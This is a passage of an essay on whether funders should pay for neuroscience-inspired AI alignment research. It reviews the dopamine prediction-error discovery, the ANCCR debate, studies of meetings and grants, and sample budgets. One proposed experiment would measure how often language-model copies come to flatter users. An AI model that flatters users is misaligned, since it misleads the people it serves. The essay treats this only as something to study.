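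By 1992, the exchange had long-term funding and one small interdisciplinary group, but hardly any institutions of its own. The RLDM conference exists because people were already applying reinforcement learning to the brain, so a funder who copied it to get a similar discovery would be copying an effect of the original discovery.

### Other programmes of the period

People study Sejnowski's group because it succeeded, so its circumstances may look more important than they were. A fairer test is to see what other programmes with similar circumstances produced.

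One programme to combine fields began at the end of the 1980s, when the James S. McDonnell Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts set out to establish cognitive neuroscience as a discipline. Pennisi reports in *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* that they committed $12 million and planned to give six institutions $1.2 million each over three years. More than a dozen universities competed, including Harvard, Oxford, MIT and a consortium to which Salk belonged. The programme also aimed to support postdoctoral work that other funders were neglecting, according to Dupont in *New Funding For Cognitive Neuroscience*. Cognitive neuroscience is now an ordinary university subject, so in that sense the programme succeeded. But it is only a loose comparison, because it paired neurobiologists with psychologists more than with computer scientists. It mainly shows that many institutions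 were willing to mix fields at the time.

The Sloan centres are a closer match. Charles Stevens, a neuroscientist at Salk, wanted to turn mathematicians, physicists, engineers and computer scientists into theoretical neuroscientists by placing them in experimental laboratories. In 1994 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for centres at Salk, Brandeis, Caltech, New York University and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The five shared $7 million over three years, about $470,000 a year each, and Sloan renewed the grants for three more. The Swartz Foundation later took over the programme, which eventually supported more than 100 postdoctoral fellows, according to The Transmitter's *Long-standing theoretical neuroscience fellowship program loses financial support*. The foundation has now decided to close it for lack of money.

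These fellows had much of what people credit for the dopamine result: training in mathematics, a place to work among experimenters, and their own funding. They had time to learn biology, whereas a postdoctoral researcher on an ordinary grant has to be useful at once. Fellows and staff from all the centres also met every year. Swartz Foundation's *Sloan-Swartz Centers for Theoretical Neurobiology* gives a short list of successful research themes, which includes the coding of information by neurons and the theory of short-term memory but not reward. New York University's centre concentrated on vision, as its full name, NYU Center for Neural Science's *Sloan-Swartz Center for Theoretical Visual Neuroscience*, suggests. Salk's centre opened after Dayan had left, so the original idea can't have come from there either.

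A funder's short list will leave out a lot, and nobody has ranked the fellows' work against the dopamine result. Still, the centres seem to have been much better at producing theorists than famous discoveries. Paul Miller, who directs the one at Brandeis, says only a handful of places did computational neuroscience when the programme began, and that probably every major research university now has a professor who can do it. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory remembers neuroscientists in the 1990s complaining that theorists were out of touch with data, a complaint he rarely hears now.

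Ann Kennedy's career as a fellow is especially relevant to alignment. She says her outside funding helped her get a place with David Anderson at Caltech, because he could try something new without risking his own grants. Anderson studies aggression and other innate social behaviour in animals, so the fellowship put a theorist in the kind of laboratory that could test ideas like Byrnes's. A funder who copied the Sloan centres could reasonably expect a few more people like her, but it would be unwise to count on another result like the dopamine one.

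### Would someone else have noticed?

Perhaps the institutions mattered less than the facts. Engineers and psychologists had produced a good theory of prediction, and dopamine neurons happened to give off a clean signal that matched it. On this view, somebody would eventually have connected the two, and a laboratory like Sejnowski's only made it happen sooner. Starkweather and Uchida, in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*, call the correspondence "exceptional" and point out that the algorithm had been developed for computer science.

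The dates support this fairly well. Other theorists published similar interpretations within three years of the Salk group's, so without that group the idea might have appeared only two or three years later. The later theorists may not have been fully independent, though, because they could have heard about the Salk work.

It is harder to argue that someone else would have made the recordings, because Schultz had no competitors and needed the years that his permanent job gave him. Patient funding is therefore the most likely of the usual conditions to have made the discovery possible, while the joint laboratory probably made it happen sooner.

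### Experiments on meetings and money

The exchange between reinforcement learning and neuroscience happened only once, but economists have tested whether meetings and grants change what scientists do. The best evidence on meetings comes from Harvard Medical School, which in 2012 offered $800,000 for new uses of medical imaging. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, randomly assigned about 400 researchers to rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people. For 90 minutes, half of each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the other half walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards, everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so researchers in different rooms had much the same written information.

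Pairs who had been in different rooms applied for a grant together 0.16% of the time, compared with 0.28% for pairs in the same room, an increase of 75%. The true effect could be anything from almost nothing to more than a doubling. The estimated increase is also small in absolute terms, at about 0.7 joint applications per room of 35 people, which contains 595 possible pairs.

Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, followed the same researchers' publications for six years. Some had worn badges that recorded whom they talked to. Meeting led to about 1.2 more joint papers for pairs who shared some interests, but about one fewer for pairs from the same field, who may have seen each other as competitors. This is encouraging for meetings between fields, as long as the two people already share some interests.

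The second test came in 2012, when the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting because of Hurricane Isaac. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2018) used data on 17,467 academics to compare how co-authorship changed among people who lost their conference and people who didn't. The cancellation made an academic 16% less likely to write an article with another participant. According to Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm*, an earlier version of the study estimated a loss of 76 joint papers, with 548 published instead of the expected 624. People at distant universities who worked on closely related subjects lost the most.

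*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared accomplished biologists under two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds a person for years and tolerates early failure, while standard grants from the US National Institutes of Health fund defined projects and have stricter renewals. The Howard Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than similar scientists on standard grants, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. But Howard Hughes chooses people it expects to do well rather than assigning funding at random, and its name and extra money may also help them. The comparison is still unusually relevant because Howard Hughes money supported Sejnowski's group.

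These studies counted applications, papers and citations in established fields, where people already had methods and results to combine. Brain-inspired alignment has few methods or results so far, so meetings may help it less.

Suppose a theory and the recordings that fit it both exist, and there is a 10% chance each year that someone connects them. The average wait is then ten years. If meetings raised that chance by 75%, as they raised joint applications at Harvard, it would be 17.5% a year and the average wait would fall to just under six years. If the theory or the recordings don't exist, the chance is zero, and a 75% increase leaves it at zero.

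### The challenge to the dopamine theory

The model case also has to be sound. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and their colleagues at UCSF proposed a different account of dopamine, called "adjusted net contingency for causal relations", or ANCCR. They think dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to search its memory for a cause. The animal learns how often a reward had a particular cue before it, then works out how likely the cue is to bring a reward:

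P(reward follows cue) = P(cue came before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose a tone sounds 100 times, sugar follows it 10 times, and the animal gets no other sugar. The tone came before every reward, so the backward association, the first term on the right, is 1. The forward prediction, the chance of sugar after a tone, is 1 × 10/100, or 10%. If the sugar stops, the forward prediction falls to zero, but the backward association stays at 1 because the animal updates it only when a reward arrives.

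ANCCR predicted dopamine release better than the classic theory did in all 11 of the group's first experiments, according to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*. For example, when mice repeatedly received sugar without warning, the classic theory predicted that the dopamine response would shrink, but it grew.

A later experiment by the same group is harder to explain away. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, some mice heard a tone and received sugar about once a minute, and others about once every ten minutes. The first group needed 94 pairings to learn and the second needed 8.8, so both took about an hour and a half of training. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after a tenth as many pairings in the second group. A standard temporal-difference model can match both groups only if someone sets its learning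 rate about ten times higher for the second.

Defenders of the prediction-error theory replied that Namboodiri's group had tested only simple versions of it. In The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, Uchida's side cites a 2020 experiment in which mice moved through a virtual corridor towards a reward. When the experimenters suddenly moved a mouse closer, its dopamine rose briefly, and when they moved it further away, its dopamine fell. Temporal-difference learning predicts this because the error depends on the change in value from one moment to the next. The defenders could not get ANCCR to produce the same signal. They also say ANCCR needs extra assumptions to explain why dopamine falls further when a likely reward is missing than when an unlikely one is missing.

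Qian, Burrell and colleagues added a direct test in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025). Mice first learned that a cue predicted a reward. When the experimenters gave extra rewards without warning, the mice licked less at the original cue and their dopamine response to it shrank. When the extra rewards had their own cue, neither changed. Qian and colleagues calculate that ANCCR predicts a decline in both cases, whereas a temporal-difference model that represents the gaps between trials predicts the actual results. A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), interpreted the experiment as reaffirming the prediction-error theory.

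Namboodiri's group answered with an experiment on forgetting in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026). Animals that stop responding to a cue usually relearn it quickly, which suggests that the memory survives. The group trained mice with two tones, A and B, each followed by sugar half the time, and then stopped rewarding tone A. Mice that heard only tone A during this phase relearned it within a few trials. Mice that also kept receiving sugar after tone B relearned tone A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. ANCCR predicts this, because each reward without tone A before it weakens the backward association.

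Some prediction-error models can also explain the difference by assuming that mice store separate memories for separate situations. To test this, the researchers gave another group tone A alone for five days before giving them tone B with sugar. These models predict that the memory of tone A should be safe by then, but this group also relearned tone A slowly. This is good evidence against these models, though another version of the prediction-error theory might still fit the results.

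Namboodiri thinks that flexibility is the real problem. In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, he describes prediction error as a family of models that researchers adjust for each experiment. His example is dopamine "ramps", the steady rises that sometimes occur as an animal approaches a reward. Under the original theory, ramps should disappear with training, because each late error raises the earlier predictions until no error remains. Its defenders have modified it to allow ramps. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that whether ramps appear depends on the time between trials, and presents ANCCR as the simpler explanation.

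Many defenders of the theory have accepted some of the criticism. In *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond* (2024), Gershman, Assad and colleagues concede that the original theory is probably too simple, and defend an extended one. Nathaniel Daw, a Princeton theorist, once told a collaborator to fit the standard model to puzzling mouse data, but the model couldn't explain why some neurons responded to sights, movements and the demands of the task. He now thinks each neuron computes an error from its own limited share of information.

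The prediction-error theory has also gained support. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025), a commentary, describes new evidence that dopamine drives learning through prediction errors, not by changing how good a reward seems. Uchida's laboratory has traced much of the error calculation to two types of neuron. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the circuit produced similar signals in untrained mice, which suggests that the animals don't have to learn to calculate the error. Namboodiri values the study but says it doesn't completely rule out ANCCR, which also compares the values of successive moments. Uchida doesn't claim that all reward learning depends on temporal-difference errors, or even on dopamine.

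As of 2026, there is good evidence that many dopamine neurons carry something close to a temporal-difference error, but much less reason to think that one simple algorithm explains how animals learn from reward. The exchange is a good example of a precise theory organising decades of experiments, but it has not settled how reward learning works. Joshua Dudman of the Janelia Research Campus worries that scientists give grants to people whose theories agree with their own. If he is right, the meetings and institutions that kept the exchange going may also have protected its central theory from competition.

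### What AI gained

Even a correct theory of dopamine would be a poor precedent for alignment if AI engineers had no use for it. The dates support the sceptics here too, because a program called TD-Gammon used temporal-difference learning to play backgammon in 1992, five years before the review by Schultz and colleagues. It reached human level during that decade. Uchida's side uses the success of such programs as evidence for their theory of the brain, so some of the support comes from AI and goes to neuroscience.

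Experience replay is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. Neuroscience may have encouraged DeepMind to use the method in its Atari agent, but computer scientists already had it. Long-Ji Lin described it for reinforcement learning in 1992, two years before a well-known report that the hippocampus replays recent experience in sleeping rats.

Image recognition is a better example of neuroscience helping AI. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges at particular places, and that others respond to the same edges over a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers modelled on these cells. Yann LeCun and others later trained similar networks with a general learning method, and descendants of those networks came to dominate computer vision after 2012. Research on the brain gave engineers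 a design they might not have tried so early, but the design needed about fifty years and a training method from outside neuroscience to succeed.

Reinforcement learning also began with ideas from experiments on animals. In both cases, AI gained from broad findings about what brains or animals do, and later measurements of single dopamine neurons added little.

Neuroscience may be able to do more for alignment than that record suggests. Engineers could improve learning algorithms without studying the brain because they could try many versions and keep the one that won the most games. They can't choose a reward function this way, because the reward function determines the score. A working example from nature would be more useful for that choice, although engineers who copied one would still struggle to tell whether the copy had worked.

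The dopamine theory doesn't provide that example. Daw says it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value. The Transmitter's account of the dispute describes a songbird experiment that illustrates this gap. Jesse Goldberg and his colleagues at Cornell gave male birds water, which normally acts as a reward, while a potential mate was responding to their song. The males' dopamine neurons stopped responding to the water and responded to the female's call instead.

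## What each missing condition would cost

A funder can pay for several of the conditions that preceded the discovery of the match between dopamine and prediction errors, but can't commission a discovery like it. Fellowship programmes and universities publish some of the prices. Laboratories seldom publish what a single experiment costs, so the prices below for experiments, postdoctoral posts and studentships are the author's estimates in 2026 US dollars. They could easily be a third too high or too low.

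### Meetings and people

Meetings are the cheapest item. eLife Ambassadors' *RLDM* puts the full cost of attending the 2019 conference in Montreal at $2,000 to $4,000 per person, including registration. Prices have risen by about 30% since then, so a two-day workshop for 20 people would cost roughly $50,000 to $100,000 if the organisers paid for everyone. A session at an existing conference would cost little more than travel. The conference in Montreal gave students $300, $600 or $900 depending on how far they flew. That is less than half the cost of the trip, but enough for someone who already wants to come. A specialist in mouse social behaviour, who has no professional reason to attend, would probably need the organisers to pay for the whole trip, at up to about $5,000.

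The cost of funding a fellow depends mostly on computing. For its winter 2027 programme, MATS offers $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. Over three months, that is $19,200 plus up to $48,000 for computing, or a maximum of about $67,000 before housing, meals and travel. Six months earlier, MATS was offering $15,000 plus $12,000 for computing for a programme of the same length. Analysing recordings of mouse neurons takes far less computing than training language models, so the cost of funding a fellow to do it has not risen in the same way.

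Anthropic pays each fellow $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month for computing, so four months cost about $125,000. Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute offers up to the same amount for a year-long project that joins AI and neuroscience, if the team has at least two lead researchers. The institute takes 8% for shared facilities, which leaves $115,000 of the maximum grant. The 2026 round is closed. Earlier grants went to subjects such as tracking Parkinson's disease from eye movements and decoding silent speech, but the format would suit an alignment question well because it pays for a first result that might persuade another funder to support the rest.

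A two-year postdoctoral post shared by an alignment group and a neuroscience laboratory would cost about $300,000. That assumes yearly costs of $80,000 for salary, $24,000 for benefits and $16,000 for travel and equipment, plus 25% for university overheads. A four-year doctoral studentship at $60,000 a year would cost $240,000. The student would have twice as long to learn both fields, but the funder would wait longer for useful work.

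A funder might avoid some of this expense by sending people to Astera, whose *Residency Program* advertises 12 to 18 months of full funding at its headquarters in California. In *Sharpening Astera's focus*, McCaleb and Chou (2026) say they are narrowing the residency to subjects where the institute has its own experts, including neuroscience and AI.

### Recordings and wiring maps

Existing recordings are free, so a neuroscientist and an alignment researcher could spend three months reanalysing an open dataset together for about $80,000. Their stipends would come to $38,400 at MATS rates, and the rest would cover housing, travel and about $20,000 of computing.

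A new experiment on social reward would cost roughly ten times as much. Over two years, a postdoctoral researcher would cost $240,000, a technician $160,000, new equipment $100,000, and animals and supplies $100,000. Overheads of 25% bring the total to $750,000. This assumes that the laboratory already has microscopes, an operating room and somewhere to keep mice. Starting from an empty room, as Schultz did, would take more money and several more years.

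Wiring maps would cost far more. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) estimates the cost of mapping every connection in one mouse brain with electron microscopes: $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the cells by computer, and $7 billion to $21 billion for correcting the computer's mistakes by hand. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the corrections would take about 100,000 person-years with today's technology.

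Payne's non-profit, E11 Bio, gives each neuron its own combination of proteins so that software can tell neighbouring cells apart. He hopes this will cut the total a hundredfold within five years, to about $80 million to $220 million. Later maps could be much cheaper. Mineault and colleagues, who include Payne, cite an estimate of $7 million per mouse, after $10 million for equipment, if the protein labels remove the need for manual correction.

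A large government grant can already pay for a map of a smaller region. Drug Target Review's *Documenting the mammalian brain using machine learning* reports that a group led from Harvard received $33 million to capture the wiring of mouse brain tissue. A map of the hypothalamus might cost a similar amount. But a map doesn't show what the cells do. To learn that, the team that mapped 523 million connections in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex had to record the neurons first, while the mouse watched videos (The New York Times, 2025). Current maps also mostly lack the strengths of connections, which may matter more than the connections themselves, according to Mineault and colleagues. For a theory of values, it would be much better to spend $750,000 on recordings before paying for a map.

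### A unit the size of Gatsby's

The £1 million a year that Times Higher Education reported at the Gatsby Unit's opening is worth about £2 million, or $2.7 million, at 2026 prices. Shared among 35 people, that is less than $80,000 each, which wouldn't cover most researchers' salaries and overheads. At a more realistic average of $150,000 each, a unit of that size would cost $5.25 million a year. Ten years would cost about $27 million at the inflation-adjusted Gatsby figure and about $53 million at $150,000 per person.

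The table sets the options side by side. "Est." marks the author's own estimates.

| Condition | Cheapest useful version | Price | Time to first result | What it can't replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Trips for five experimenters to an existing conference | $25,000 (est.) | Days | Time to work together |
| Meetings | Two-day workshop for 20 | $50,000–$100,000 (est.) | Days for contacts, months for a prediction | Data to test the prediction |
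| Shared data | Two people reanalysing open recordings | $80,000 (est.) | 3 months | Recordings of social reward |
| Shared data | New recording experiment | $750,000 (est.) | 1–2 years | A theory that predicts the result |
| Shared data | Wiring map of part of a mouse brain | About $33 million | Several years | Recordings of activity |
| People who know both fields | One MATS fellow for 12 weeks | Up to $67,000, plus living costs | 3 months | Experience of running experiments |
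| People who know both fields | Shared postdoctoral post, two years | $300,000 (est.) | 6–12 months | A supervisor in each field |
| People who know both fields | Doctoral studentship, four years | $240,000 (est.) | 2–3 years | Senior researchers |
| Joint laboratory | Seed grant for two investigators | Up to $125,000 | 1 year | Daily contact |
| Joint laboratory and patient funding | Unit of 35 people, ten years | $27–53 million (est.) | 3–5 years | A question worth ten years |

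### One million dollars over three years

Both budgets below are the author's illustrations, not any funder's plans. The smaller one pays for people to make predictions before paying for animals.

| Item | Arithmetic | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop for 20 people | 20 × $4,000 | $80,000 |
| Three pairs working on open data and models | 3 × $80,000 | $240,000 |
| Visits between laboratories | 8 × $5,000 | $40,000 |
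| Part-time coordinator | 3 years × $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Two pilot recordings | 2 × $125,000 | $250,000 |
| Shared postdoctoral post | 2 years × $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Total | | $1,000,000 |

The workshop would come first, because people need to meet before they can form pairs. The pairs would then work for three months. The first year, including half the visits and a year of the coordinator's time, would cost $370,000. The other $630,000 would remain unspent until the pairs reported.

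One pair might test shard theory by rewarding copies of an open language model in different situations. Before training, the pair would write down how often they expect each copy to flatter users in a new situation. A second year of funding would be justified if at least one pair's prediction came closer to the results than a simple baseline, such as the guess that all the copies would behave alike. The funder could then pay for the postdoctoral post and ask two laboratories to add a social reward to their existing experiments.

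If none of the three pairs could name a numerical result that would count against its theory, the funder should stop funding the work. A wrong prediction would be less discouraging than no prediction, because a theory has to be fairly precise before it can fail. The dopamine theorists were partly wrong about what would happen when juice came early, and they learned from the error where their model needed work.

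### Ten million dollars over three years

The larger budget pays for a small joint laboratory at a university that already has the equipment. Its postdoctoral researchers would split their time between AI models and theory, and separate staff would run the recordings.

| Item | Arithmetic | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two leaders, one from each field | 2 × 3 years × $250,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Six postdoctoral researchers | 6 × 3 years × $150,000 | $2,700,000 |
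| Four doctoral students | 4 × $240,000 | $960,000 |
| Two new recording experiments | 2 × $750,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Computing | 3 years × $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Three workshops | 3 × $80,000 | $240,000 |
| Visitors and administration | | $200,000 |
| A fourth year's pay for leaders and postdoctoral researchers | 2 × $250,000 + 6 × $150,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Total | | $10,000,000 |

The fourth year's pay is included because people won't leave a secure career for a post that could end at the first disappointing result. The students' funding covers their full four years for the same reason.

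The first result to look for is whether the cells that supply the social reward in mice come to respond to a tone played shortly before a companion returns. If they do, and by about the amount the group predicted, the laboratory should continue. This result would be the first good evidence for the kind of circuit Byrnes proposes, and the group could try to build a similar circuit into an AI system's reward function.

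The case for stopping would be strong if, in both experiments, the mice clearly learned what the tone meant but the cells kept responding only to the companion, and nobody in the group had a theory that predicted this. One negative experiment wouldn't be enough, since the researchers might have recorded from the wrong cells. After two years about $3.9 million would remain, enough to let the staff find other jobs and the students finish.

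Three years is a short trial for this work. The same $10 million spread over ten years would support six or seven people but leave nothing for experiments. A funder who believes the dopamine story is mainly explained by patience might prefer the longer trial, and could choose people who already have access to a laboratory.

### What money can hurry

Money can produce a workshop or a computing budget within weeks. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a $10 million grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reports that the institute hoped to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and up to 100 by September 2027.

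Neuroscientists would be harder to bring in that quickly. A mathematician can start work as soon as they have a laptop, but an experimenter needs animals, permits and months of training sessions before the first useful recording. Doubling the grant wouldn't halve the wait, but it could pay for a second laboratory to try a different group of cells at the same time, which would reduce the risk of spending two years on the wrong ones. Training people would take even longer, since a student who starts a joint doctorate in 2027 will finish in 2031.

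Funding can't reliably produce a theory precise enough to test. A funder can give more theorists time to look for one and connect them with experimenters who will tell them when a prediction is too vague. But temporal-difference learning drew on decades of work in psychology and engineering that nobody had commissioned for the purpose. The first budget is therefore based on the assumption that the theory is the condition most likely to be missing, and it includes a check for one before most of the money is spent.

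Charities can't buy the AI companies' private data either. A graph of how a leading model's rewards and honesty changed during training might be more useful to theorists than a new mouse experiment. A company could probably produce one for very little money, so the obstacle is getting the company's permission.

### The same money spent on language models

A million dollars would pay for about eight fellows on Anthropic's terms. Anthropic says more than 80% of its earlier fellows produced papers, so the funder could expect six or seven papers in less than a year. Alternatively, the money could fund 20 grants as large as the biggest in Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), which offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on open models. After its first year, the neuroscience budget would have produced three short projects and possibly no papers.

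Language models have advantages besides speed. Researchers can repeat an experiment on the system they are worried about, or on a close relative of it, whereas a result from mice has to hold in people and then in machines. AI can also do some of the research. Resolution, a new organisation, argues in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that leading models can now make real progress on alignment theory, and it plans to use them to speed up both theory and experiments. It also argues that superintelligence may arrive within a few years. If it is right about the timing, a doctoral student who finishes in 2031 will be too late to help.

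The best argument for brain-inspired work is that nearly everyone else is studying the same kind of system. McCaleb warns that concentrating on transformers, the design behind today's language models, could keep the field on one approach while better ones go unexplored. His concern is mainly how to build AI, and he has a large investment in the alternative, but the argument applies at least as well to safety. If methods developed on current models all fail for a shared reason, such as relying on what an observer can see, more projects of that type will add little. A correct account of how people come to be honest in private might not have the same weakness.

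It also helps that the two kinds of work draw on different people. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new safety organisations, names talent as the bottleneck. A specialist in the mouse hypothalamus probably wasn't going to join a language-model team, so paying that person to study social reward takes almost nothing away from such a team. But the machine-learning researcher in each pair could easily be working on something more urgent.

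As a rough calculation, suppose a tested theory of how learners acquire values, available in time to use, would be worth $100 million to a funder. That isn't extravagant, since Coefficient Giving approved more than that for Resolution. Spending $1 million would then make sense if it raised the chance of getting such a theory by at least one percentage point, and spending $10 million would make sense if it raised the chance by at least ten.

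One point seems plausible for the smaller budget, particularly since most of its first year would go on experiments with open language models, which could be useful even if the neuroscience led nowhere. Ten points is very hard to defend today because neither Byrnes's theory nor shard theory predicts a number, though it would be much easier after a successful first year. A funder with $10 million should therefore probably start with the small budget and keep the rest for current models until there is a prediction to test.

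### What the new money changed

By 2026 Coefficient Giving, the main safety funder, could easily have paid for either budget. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. Project Tailwind offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, according to Astral Codex Ten, so both illustrative budgets fall within its limits. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* also describes a $1 million round in July that offered $5,000 to $50,000 per project, enough for a modest reanalysis.

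There is a recent precedent for paying a field to meet. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation, Anthropic and OpenAI committed $15 million to help mathematicians adapt to AI, partly through workshops, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026). The 20-person workshop would cost less than 1% of that.

Much more money may follow. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Anthropic did so in November. Its founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. But many employees can't sell or give away most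 of their shares until spring 2027, and only part of the money will go to AI safety.

It could also shrink quickly. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose most of their value within two years, and suspects that several big safety funders depend heavily on AI investments. One person he consulted passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. A ten-year promise backed by AI shares is therefore less secure than Sainsbury's was. The funder could fix this by selling enough shares at the start to cover the whole sum. For a Gatsby-sized unit, that is $53 million at most, a third of the grant to Resolution.

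The new money has also raised some salaries. A fellowship at $3,850 a week is equivalent to about $200,000 a year, and Resolution says it pays well above academic norms. The shared post in the first budget pays $80,000. A neuroscientist might welcome that salary, but a good machine-learning researcher would give up more than half of what an alignment fellowship pays. Doubling the salary would add about $260,000 to the cost of the two-year post, including benefits and overheads.

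The scarcest resource may now be people who can judge the proposal. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists with tens of billions of dollars to spend and very few advisers to vet the options. A $1 million project on mice and language models could take as long to assess as a $20 million project of a familiar kind, so a busy grantmaker has good reason to choose the larger one. Coefficient Giving also filters out Tailwind proposals that aren't directly related to catastrophic risks from AI, and a plan to record from the hypothalamus could be rejected unless its first page explained the connection.

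This problem is cheap to solve. A funder could pay a few neuroscientists to review proposals for several days each, for perhaps $20,000 in total. Or it could add money to a joint scheme like Stanford's, where people who understand the experiments already choose the winners, and ask for one or two projects on how animals acquire social values.
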